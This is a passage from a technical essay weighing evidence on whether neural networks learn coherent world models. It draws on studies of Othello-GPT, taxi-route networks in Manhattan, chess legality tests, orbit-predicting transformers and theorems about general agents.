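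Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is more sceptical still. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), he defines a world model as a stable internal representation of a set of things that the system keeps up to date, like the board inside a chess program. He argues that language models have no such representation, and points out that nobody can find where a language model stores its information about a given person. In chess, models of the time played well in familiar openings and then made illegal moves. ChatGPT could explain correctly that a queen may not jump over a knight, and then try to make that move in a game. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, made illegal moves after as few as four moves.

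These games are evidence about models from 2025, not about today's. Marcus's argument from the missing database is also weak, because researchers found a representation of the board in Othello-GPT without finding anything that looks like a database, and others have since decoded board positions from networks trained on chess. The queen example is better evidence, because a model that states a rule and then breaks it contradicts itself, and no amount of stored knowledge about chess makes up for that.

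One reply to the sceptics is that a model may consist entirely of heuristics. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an essay from 2024, proposes that networks learn simple local functions, use the outputs of some as inputs to others, and generalise by combining them in ways that never occurred in training. On this view, one could say that Othello-GPT has a model of the game and that the model works through heuristics, much as one can describe a program without listing its machine instructions. The essay concedes that enough heuristics could imitate anything, so some versions of the idea cannot be refuted. It also notes that simple rules are the easiest for researchers to find, so they may seem more important than they are.

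The 1986 networks support this reply up to a point. The room network held only pairwise tendencies, and each pattern in Smolensky's circuit network covered only a few quantities. Both are bags of heuristics if judged by the size of their parts, but the circuit network nearly always found the right answer. Small, local rules can therefore make up a world model on the constraint account.

The important difference in 1986 was that the parts could correct one another. The current in Smolensky's circuit appears in more than one law, so the other laws can correct a value that satisfies only one. Othello-GPT can make some corrections of this kind. When the A4 rule wrongly marks B4 as "yours", later neurons can change it back. But the same rule also marked D4, and correcting B4 does not guarantee that D4 will be corrected. A settling network would keep updating, but Othello-GPT stops after eight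 layers whether or not its rules agree.

The arithmetic rules interact even less across questions. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. A model could therefore answer 226 − 68 with 148 and still answer 158 + 68 with 226. These answers conflict, because addition undoes subtraction. Nothing in the mechanism that Nikankin and colleagues describe would compare them. In the room network, the same weight is used to infer the refrigerator from the oven and the oven from the refrigerator, so the two inferences can't conflict in this way.

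A network might give answers that agree without settling, if training had adjusted its separate rules to fit one another. Finding many small rules inside the network doesn't show whether this has happened. That requires checking whether its answers agree, especially on questions that training never covered.

### Where the three views part

That leaves four questions on which the views give different advice.

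One question is whether accurate performance shows coherence. On the sceptical view, a large collection of heuristics would also produce high accuracy on familiar questions. A supporter of the representation view would want to know whether the network also encodes the state. On the constraint account, the test is instead to compare the network's answers with one another to see whether they are coherent.

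Another test is whether structure carries over to new tasks. If a network has learned how a domain works, learning one task in it should make a second one easier. Rules tied to the first task would help much less. A readable state would help by an amount somewhere in between, since a network may encode the board and still not use that encoding when the task changes.

The views also differ on whether a network that learns a new fact will draw its consequences. The constraint account depends on this more than the others do. A sceptic expects the network to draw only the consequences that resemble its training examples. The representation view makes no definite prediction, because it concerns the state at one moment and doesn't require a new fact to change anything else.

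A model that can't derive something in one pass may manage it by writing out the steps. On the constraint account, that could be genuine propagation of constraints, like long multiplication on paper. A sceptic may see only familiar patterns of written argument. Someone who looks for the state in the network's activity has to decide whether text the model has just written is part of the model.

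## Does accurate performance show a coherent model?

A network can predict nearly every next move correctly without having learned which positions are the same and which are different. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tests of whether a network has learned this. The tests compare the network's answers with one another and don't require looking inside it. They apply to any domain that is a finite automaton, which means it has a limited number of states and moves, and a fixed rule that determines whether each move is legal in each state and, if it is, which state comes next. Othello and a street map are both examples.

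### States as sets of possible futures

A corridor of four rooms, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, is a small automaton. The moves are L and R, walking into an end wall is illegal, and every history starts in room 1. The histories R and RRL both lead to room 2, and RR leads to room 3.

Rooms 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, so nobody can tell them apart by looking only one move ahead. They differ two moves ahead, because RR is legal only from room 2 and LL only from room 3. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, implies that if an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other. Two histories therefore lead to the same state in such an automaton exactly when they allow the same continuations.

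Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives each move in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. Their compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. They sample 30 continuations after one history, and the pair fails if the network rejects any of them after the other.

The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and uses the shortest continuations that are legal only after the first history. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts only after the first history. Precision is the share of continuations the network accepts only after the first history that are in fact legal only after that history.

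The table applies the tests to three ways of generating moves in the corridor, using continuations of two moves.

| Generator | Legal next moves | Same continuations after R and RRL? | Separates R from RR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks L or R at random | All in rooms 2 and 3, half in rooms 1 and 4 | Yes | No |
| Turns round only at a wall | All | No | Yes |
| Picks any legal move | All | Yes | Yes |

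The generator that turns only at walls never makes an illegal move. But it follows R with RR and RRL with LR, even though both histories end in room 2. The random generator treats these two histories the same only because it treats every history the same.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has learned the whole automaton if it gives every legal next move, and no illegal ones, after every possible history. They also show that being nearly right guarantees very little. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A generator that picks a column at random keeps no information about the board, and its move is illegal only if that column is full. With 1,000 rows, its moves are legal in more than 99% of states, but its distinction recall is zero. The measure has to compare sequences longer than a single move because different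 boards can allow many of the same continuations. One pair of boards shares about 8.8 × 10²⁷ legal continuations of 29 moves, although some continuation of four moves is legal on only one of them.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained three networks on driving directions in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The first network had 89 million parameters and trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. The other two had 1.5 billion parameters each. One trained on 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and the other trained on 91 million random walks.

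| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid rides without detours | With 1% detours | With 10% | With 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

All three networks did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and 97% of the first network's routes between pairs of places that were not in its training data were the shortest possible. For the detours, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they replaced one turn in a hundred, almost a third of the first network's rides failed.

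The first two networks have low recall partly because they favor some legal routes over others. A network trained on shortest routes can be expected to give a legal but pointless turn a probability below 1%, and the measure then counts that turn as one the network classifies as illegal. The detour results are harder to explain this way, because there the networks produced invalid rides.

The random-walk network's scores also depend heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of one in 10,000, its compression rises to 0.79 while its recall stays at 0.97. At one in a million, compression reaches 0.99 but recall falls to 0.11.

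Vafa and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the map implied by the random-walk network's directions for 6,400 pairs of places. Their program followed each route on the real map and added a false street only when the route could not otherwise continue. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map had far fewer false streets. They concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional mistakes in using a correct map.

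### Othello and seating puzzles

Othello-GPT, whose internal board earlier researchers had read and edited, did better on the same measures. It scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall. A version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27, although the two networks had performed about equally on the older tests. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, 97% of Othello-GPT's games remained valid, compared with 5% for the championship-trained network. In both domains, networks learned more of the structure from random data than from skilled play, presumably because skilled players visit few of the possible positions.

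Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles with three people and three seats. A state is the set of arrangements that fit the clues so far, and a further clue is legal if it leaves at least one arrangement. Two lists of clues that leave the same arrangements should allow the same further clues. The puzzles are therefore close to a direct test of the constraint account. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full seating, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The eight models' compression scores ranged from 0.08 for Llama 2 to 0.53 for the larger Qwen 1.5.

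These scores understate how accurately the models judge individual clues. A pair of clue lists fails if the model's verdicts differ on any of five further clues. A model that judged each clue correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would give matching verdicts on one clue 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and on all five only 37% of the time. On the same assumption, GPT-4's score corresponds to about 84% accuracy. That is still poor for a puzzle with six possible arrangements, but it points to unreliable application of constraints as much as to missing ones. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

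### A good map and a lost taxi

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and found that it encoded the map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activity at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activity to change the taxi's represented position to an intersection next to its goal. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the turn that reached the goal from the new position in more than half the trials. The activity also encoded the streets, since at intersections withheld from the probes, their predictions of where a legal move would lead were correct 89% of the time.

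They traced the illegal turns to the network losing track of which intersection the taxi was at. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap in a small part of the network's activity. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can interfere, and the network may then make a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happens mostly when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its goal, which almost never occurred in training. Such situations made up 5.4% of the states in a rerun of the map test but 57% of the illegal outcomes. The clean comparison map from 2024 was based on the assumption that errors fall at random, so it didn't rule out this explanation.

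Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the network's activity correctly indicated the intersection where both histories ended. Moving the goal further away while keeping the routes fixed lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17. The test therefore measured both how hard the rest of the ride was and whether the network recognised the two histories as equivalent. Artificially strengthening the signal for the true position raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate under heavy detours from 63% to 72%. The improvement was only partial, so a weak position signal does not explain all of the failures.

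I take this to overturn the 2024 verdict for one network out of three.

The tests found that its answers conflict, but mostly because it applies a nearly correct map from the wrong position. The finding of incoherence still holds for the two networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections in them, and their street probes were right less than a quarter of the time. (The 2024 probe had read the position correctly 91% of the time in the first of these networks, so the size of the gap depends on the probe.) These two networks are the best evidence that a network can perform accurately without a coherent model.

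Changes in training help somewhat. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks and found that this training raised the street probe's accuracy from 82% to 95%, but compression only from 0.52 to 0.56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a network trained on shortest routes has better compression and is more robust to rare detours when it has to predict several tokens ahead.

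### Searching for an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity avoid choosing a threshold by testing a narrower property. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal history. Soundness is a more realistic requirement than recovering the full automaton, because E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can be sure of identifying the exact set of valid sequences from valid examples alone, even for finite automata. A learner can, in theory, come to generate only valid sequences.

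The 24 chess networks, each with 86 million parameters, were trained on six sets of games using four methods. In the test, a program plays White and the network plays Black, always choosing its most probable move. For each of its legal moves, the program adds up the probabilities the network gives to the most likely illegal replies, then plays the move with the highest total. The network fails if it makes an illegal move or wrongly announces the end of the game. Each network played from 1,000 openings taken from its own training games. The table shows results for the six networks trained by ordinary next-token prediction.

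| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Games in which the search forced an error |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 100% |
| 8 million by chess engines | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| 16 million by people online | 99.9% | 48.1% |

The networks trained on large sets of real games look much sounder than the rest, partly because their moves lead to familiar positions. Balogh and Jelasity started some games with random legal moves instead of a known opening, using a simpler search that considers only the most likely illegal reply. The failure rate of the network trained on online games rose from just under 40% with known openings to 67% after twenty random moves and 86% after sixty. The failure rate also depends on the search. Playing the move to which the network gave the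 lowest probability, as in the harsher taxi detours, exposed an error in only about 7% of the same network's games from known openings.

Training on more games reduced failures fairly consistently. Training the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves had mixed effects. This method addresses a weakness of next-token prediction, which does little to teach a network to separate illegal moves from merely bad ones. With the online games as training data, it raised the share of legal moves in ordinary play to 99.98%, but the search still forced an error in 95% of games. However, the failure rates under the two training methods are not really comparable, because a network trained to treat all legal moves equally doesn't learn to play well, and its games last longer. Against a random opponent they averaged 132 moves instead of 50, which leaves more chances for mistakes.

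Many of the networks also broke down abruptly after 150 moves, the length of the longest game in training. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks have no abstract board, since the rules of chess are the same on move 151. But the breakdown could also occur because networks of this design attach a learned label to each position in the sequence, and the labels for later positions were never trained. The failures before move 150 are better evidence that the networks have no abstract board. A further 24 networks of a newer design, whose errors mostly came before that point, failed in much the same way.

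### When competence does require a model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which seems to be the opposite result. They define a model as an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. This definition is closer to the constraint account than to the representation view because it concerns the rules that link states.

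The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, whose probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions, sees the full state, and chooses without randomness. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every one of these goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

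|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.3, n is 101 and the agent is half as successful as the best possible one, the error is at most about 0.09. Longer goals or a better agent make the bound tighter.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door with probability 0.3, a value the observer doesn't know. The agent can satisfy its goal in either of two ways: by pressing the lever ten times and having the door open at most r times, or by pressing it ten times and having the door open more than r times. Its actions show which one it is pursuing. The door opens at most twice with probability 0.38, and at most three times with probability 0.65. An ideal agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 2 and on "at most r" when r is 3. From that switch, the observer can infer that the probability of the door opening on each press is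 between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a hundred presses, the range would be about 0.01 wide. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which adds to the error. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All these agents failed completely at some goals, so they violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

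None of this contradicts the taxi and chess results, because those networks don't meet the condition. A street map involves no chance, so every P is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. An agent that met the condition in Manhattan would have every street right, and its performance would not collapse after a detour. Making near-perfect next moves is a much weaker achievement. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an observer can infer nothing about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at goals it must reach with its next action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best now, which is compatible with any value of P.

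The theorem also does not show that an agent with a good model will perform well. Richens and colleagues note that such an agent could still fail at many goals, for instance because it plans badly. The random-walk taxi network seems to be an example. The proof also does not show that an agent uses its model to plan, only that its choices contain the information in the model.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions and identified limits. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires competence only on average, but points out that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is competent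 at only some of the goals, the same behaviour would do just as well under some false model of the environment, so behaviour alone can't identify the true one.

### What would settle the question

For a particular network, the most informative behavioural evidence would come from testing it in a domain whose rules the experimenters know completely, with goals and histories unlike those in training. They would need to search for failures, since a random sample of chess games misses most of them. They should also report the rate of conflicts per answer, because a test that fails a pair for one mismatch in 30 long continuations can't distinguish a rare error from a false map. If the network did well at long goals across the whole domain, the theorem would make the sceptical view hard to defend, whatever the network's internal rules looked like.

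Failures need further testing, because they can come from a wrong constraint or from a right one applied in the wrong state. A network with a false street in its map should make the same wrong turn at that intersection whichever route it takes there. A network that tracks its position incorrectly should make the wrong turn only on some routes, and correcting its internal position should fix the error. Experimenters can check both predictions in a taxi network, but not yet for most of what a chatbot talks about, because nobody has a complete list of the states or legal continuations. For those subjects, they have to answer the question one small domain at a time.

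## Does a network carry the structure over to new tasks?

The automaton tests examine a network only on its original task of continuing a sequence. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how trained networks generalise when adapted to new tasks from the same domain with little data. In the best-known case, a network that predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly gave absurd answers about the force of gravity, even after being retrained on samples of the true force.

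### The inductive bias probe

A few examples never determine how a learner should treat new cases, so it must also rely on its own tendencies, called its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned how a domain works should prefer generalisations that depend only on the domain's state. Their inductive bias probe tests this with many small, artificial tasks.

In the simplest domain, something moves left or right along a row of up to five positions, or stays put, much like the corridor in the automaton tests. The probe has four steps:

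1. Train a network to predict the next move.
2. Label each position 0 or 1 at random.
3. Fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training briefly on new data. Here the data are 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of the position where it ends.
4. Record the labels that the network gives to other sequences.

The researchers repeat steps 2 to 4 with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time. The sequences R and RRL both end in position 2, so a network that generalises by position should give them the same label. Two measures summarise the results:

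R-IB = P(same label | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same label | different states)

R-IB measures how well the network respects the state, and D-IB measures how well it distinguishes states. A network that labels everything 1 would score perfectly on R-IB and fail D-IB. Because the labels are random, even a perfect learner gives two different positions the same label about half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is a perfect score and 0 is the score of an uninformative model.

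The state of a solar system varies continuously, so two orbits are almost never in exactly the same state. For orbits, the researchers instead use an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state as input. The network passes if it treats two orbits as similar whenever the oracle does.

### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the positions of the planets and the Sun every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. A forecast that every planet stays where it is would explain over 99.8% one step ahead, so the network's figure slightly overstates its skill. But after 100 steps, the network's squared error was still only about a thousandth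 of that forecast's.

Newton's laws determine where the planets go next from the system's state, which consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network did not generalise on the basis of this state. After fine-tuning on simple functions of the state, it often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

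The researchers then asked for the force itself. By Newton's law, it is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our own solar system, with the true force for 1% of the moments, and its forces for the other moments were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and had a program search for a formula that described its answers. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five leave out distance altogether. When the program searched the oracle's answers instead, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

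Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample, which is probably too strong. All five samples of 1,000 answers came from the same fine-tuned network, and the program that searched for a formula could combine only a few operations, including sines and cosines. If no short formula fits the answers, the program may well return a different poorly fitting formula each time. The experiment shows that the answers follow no simple law, but not that the network uses several laws.

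### Random labels and real questions

The researchers ran the probe on five network designs, in the row of positions and in Othello, and the table shows three of them. An RNN is an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. Mamba-2 is a newer, related design. The "untrained" networks learned each new task from random weights. The last column gives accuracy on the more natural task of saying which colour has more discs on the board.

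| Network | R-IB, five positions | D-IB, five positions | R-IB, Othello | D-IB, Othello | Which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0% |
| RNN, untrained | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 75.5% |
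| RNN, pretrained | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2% |

The networks did well when the row had only two positions, but their scores fell as the row got longer. Yet on the original task, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. In Othello, pretraining did not make the transformer better at respecting the board, and it made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards.

The last column is hard to reconcile with that verdict. Pretraining cut the transformer's errors on the colour question from 24.6% to 4.4%, so the transformer evidently carried something about the board over to the new task. Pretraining also helped with questions about the two halves of the board and about its edges. The random labels may explain the difference. They don't train a network to use features such as the number of black discs, and the Othello probe covers only 210 orderings of the same ten opening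 moves.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores, summarized by the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), also transfer better. Their tables give little support for this. Among the pretrained networks, the RNN has the highest ratio, about 3.1, but does worst on all three natural tasks.

The finding about which boards the networks confuse is more convincing. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. A network fine-tuned to output the whole board often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves, so it had recovered just enough of the position to choose the next move.

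Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced this to the training signal. Training on next-move prediction directly rewards a network for encoding only the squares that affect which moves are legal. The other squares get some signal indirectly, because later predictions use activity computed earlier in the game, and because the same weights operate at every move, including moves where those squares matter. When Rofin and colleagues measured each contribution during training, the direct signal had no detectable effect on how well the network encoded squares irrelevant to the next move, but both indirect signals helped it encode them. The network therefore encodes the whole board, but some squares less reliably.

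### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict orbits very accurately. Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of force and motion that also apply to a falling stone. Vafa and colleagues ask whether their network also went from predicting orbits to learning laws that apply more widely.

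An even less general predictor would estimate missing values from neighbouring ones, like the table of falling distances. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts a device that predicts Mars's place in the sky from smooth curves through past observations with one that computes the positions of the Earth and Mars and derives the direction from them. Only the second would be much help in predicting where Mars appears from Venus. With Newton's law, one could also predict Mars's path after a collision.

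On the constraint account, Kepler's ellipse is also a constraint, and a network that uses it has a world model of undisturbed orbits. Some networks also find regularities that link different orbits. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a network whose internal frequencies follow Kepler's third law, which says that a planet's orbital frequency is proportional to the −1.5 power of its orbit's size. The fitted power was −1.4991. Such a network might still have nothing that corresponds to force.

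*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives a simple case in which even perfect prediction could not reveal the law. Suppose an object circles a centre at distance 1 and speed 1. Its acceleration toward the centre at distance r might be 1/r², as with gravity, or r, as with a spring. Both equal 1 at distance 1, so the two laws produce exactly the same motion. Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 would distinguish them, since it would start accelerating at 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second.

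The orbits that Vafa and colleagues used were better evidence than a single circular orbit, because they varied in size and shape and together determined how acceleration changes with distance. They hardly determined force, though, because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path. The comparison with the oracle is somewhat unfair because only the oracle received the masses. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, and still got a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁e^(−r). The missing masses can't explain why the network got the direction of the force wrong, because direction doesn't depend on mass.

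The way the researchers encoded positions may explain more. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The Sun's pull changes the Earth's weekly movement by about 0.015 units from one week to the next, or roughly one bin. Three successive positions therefore give very little information about the force. To predict well, a network has to combine many positions, and fitting an ellipse is a good way to do that.

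### Changes that lead from Kepler towards Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest changes to a transformer that would make it compute forces. They found three, which they tested on a simpler set of orbits with one planet and a fixed star.

The first change concerns the bins, each of which starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a bin's location explained only 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. In experiments on simple waves with V bins and D training tokens, the unexplained share of the variation was roughly 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15, so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same quality. Using fewer bins reduces the problem, and feeding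 in the coordinates as plain numbers removes it.

Another difficulty with plain numbers is that small errors build up when the network predicts from its own predictions. Vafa and colleagues had tried plain numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues' second change was to add random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect input. With a suitable amount of noise, plain numbers worked better than bins at every data set size they tested.

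These two changes produced an accurate network that fits ellipses. Only the third change, a limit on how many past positions the network can use, led the network to represent forces. Under Newton's laws, two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one if the time step is small. The table shows how much of the variation in two kinds of quantity a linear probe could explain from the network's activity.

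| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The typical error at 99.9% is ten times smaller than at 90%. But the network with 100 positions made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. Training for accuracy alone therefore doesn't push a network from Kepler to Newton, and may push it the other way.

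Liu and colleagues did not repeat the adaptation test, and their probes leave room for doubt. Acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²

which is a weighted sum of the network's two inputs and its output. A linear probe could read much of the force from any accurate network that keeps these three positions in its activity, even if the network never uses force to make its prediction. The researchers did not edit the force to find out. The limit of two positions also builds in a fact about physics that they knew beforehand, though a far less specific one than the law of gravity.

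Christou, Kar and colleagues ran a version of the adaptation test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026). They fine-tuned each network with 25 true forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. A plain transformer averaged 0.337 over 16 cases. This is very poor, because the force points from the planet to the star and both positions are in the input. It suggests that the network has trouble with basic geometry, before any law of gravity is involved.

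The best network averaged 0.544. It used positions relative to the star, and its training included predicting how its own activity for each body would change from one moment to the next. With no further training, it also did better than the plain network on more elongated orbits (0.508 against 0.308) and with a star of twice the mass (0.413 against 0.271). Each figure comes from one training run, and 0.544 is still far from a match with Newton's laws.

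Christou and colleagues also taught a network a constraint directly by training it to give angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as an extra output. Over five runs, the average squared error of the generated orbits fell from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units, although the extra output isn't used to generate them. The same network's results on force adaptation were mixed. Learning a constraint can therefore improve a network's performance on its original task without reliably helping it on the next one.

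### A theorem about many tasks

Training a network only to predict positions does little to make it represent anything else. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) prove that a large enough variety of tasks can change this, if the network is also biased toward simple solutions.

In this setting, d hidden variables, each either +1 or −1, generate the data. Any function of these variables can be written as a sum of terms, each of which multiplies some of the variables together. The function's degree is the largest number of variables in any one term, and it serves as a measure of complexity. The complexity of a solution that works in stages is the sum of the degrees of its stages.

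For a single task, computing the hidden variables first takes at least as much work as going straight from data to answer. With many tasks, the network can compute the variables once and reuse them. This takes less work overall once the work saved across tasks exceeds d², where d is the number of hidden variables (100 for ten variables).

That still leaves open which variables the network will store. Suppose the world consists of two switches, a and b, each either +1 or −1. A network could store a and b, or it could store a and the product ab, which is +1 when the switches match. Both codes contain all the information. The question "Is b up?" has degree 1 in the first code and degree 2 in the second, since b = a × ab, while "Do the switches match?" has degree 2 in the first and degree 1 in the second. Zhang and colleagues show that if all possible tasks are equally likely, every code has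 the same average degree. If tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables are even slightly more common, the true variables give the lowest average degree. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the lowest-degree solution recovers every hidden variable, though not their order or which value counts as +1.

The assumptions are strong. The network must solve every task perfectly with the simplest possible solution, and nobody has shown that ordinary training achieves this. The data must determine the hidden variables, but they don't determine the mass of a light planet. The answer to some tasks must also be a single hidden variable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation but suspect that such tasks are often unnecessary. They also prove that a network with unsuitable building blocks can learn a scrambled version of the variables. In a small experiment on thrown and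 colliding objects, they replaced half of a transformer's usual activation functions with x and x², and its predictions improved for objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes.

The theorem is mainly relevant to the representation view, because it is about recovering a state's variables, not the domain's rules. But it helps explain the orbit results. The most efficient code depends on the tasks, and for a network that only has to continue ellipses, that code may well be the ellipse's parameters.

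### A missing constraint or an unused one?

Poor adaptation doesn't by itself show that a network lacks a constraint. Vafa and colleagues gave three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them. The prompt mentioned a planet and a sun but did not explain that the ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. Newton's law was certainly in their training text, so it is more likely that they failed to recognize that it applied than that they lacked it.

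Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it may damage the structure it is supposed to reveal. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises this concern in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics".

The opposite mistake is to credit a network with good rules because it does well and its activity encodes the state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that use a learned simulator to control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum. They took one successful agent, TD-MPC2, removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with its simulator alone. Agents that had learned from images did much worse on two of the three machines, because the removed parts had been making up for a bad simulator. In a separate check, adding noise to the transitions of a perfect simulator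 lowered the reward, but a probe could still read the state perfectly.

Experimenters could check whether the orbit network lacks the law or has it but didn't use it by testing the network, without adapting it, on a case where Newton's laws give the right prediction and a fitted ellipse doesn't. For example, they could halve a planet's speed partway round a circular orbit. By Newton's laws, the planet then falls toward the Sun until it is a seventh of its old distance away. Two positions after the change are enough to predict this, but a network that fits an ellipse to the whole history would keep using the old circle for a while. If a network predicts the fall but still fails the force test, it has the law in some form and fine-tuning didn't make use of it.

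A failure on both tests would be harder to interpret, because no orbit in training ever changes suddenly. Experimenters could address this by training the network on sudden changes to the orbits of distant planets, then testing it on near ones. They would also need to know that the force test can detect the law when it is there. The two-position network of Liu and colleagues is a natural choice for checking this. If that network also failed, the test would probably be at fault.

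## Do language models draw the consequences of facts they were trained on?

Fine-tuning can teach a language model a single new fact. An experimenter can then ask the model a question whose answer follows from that fact but never appeared in training. If the model holds the relevant constraint and applies it to what training stored in its weights, it should answer correctly.

### The reversal curse

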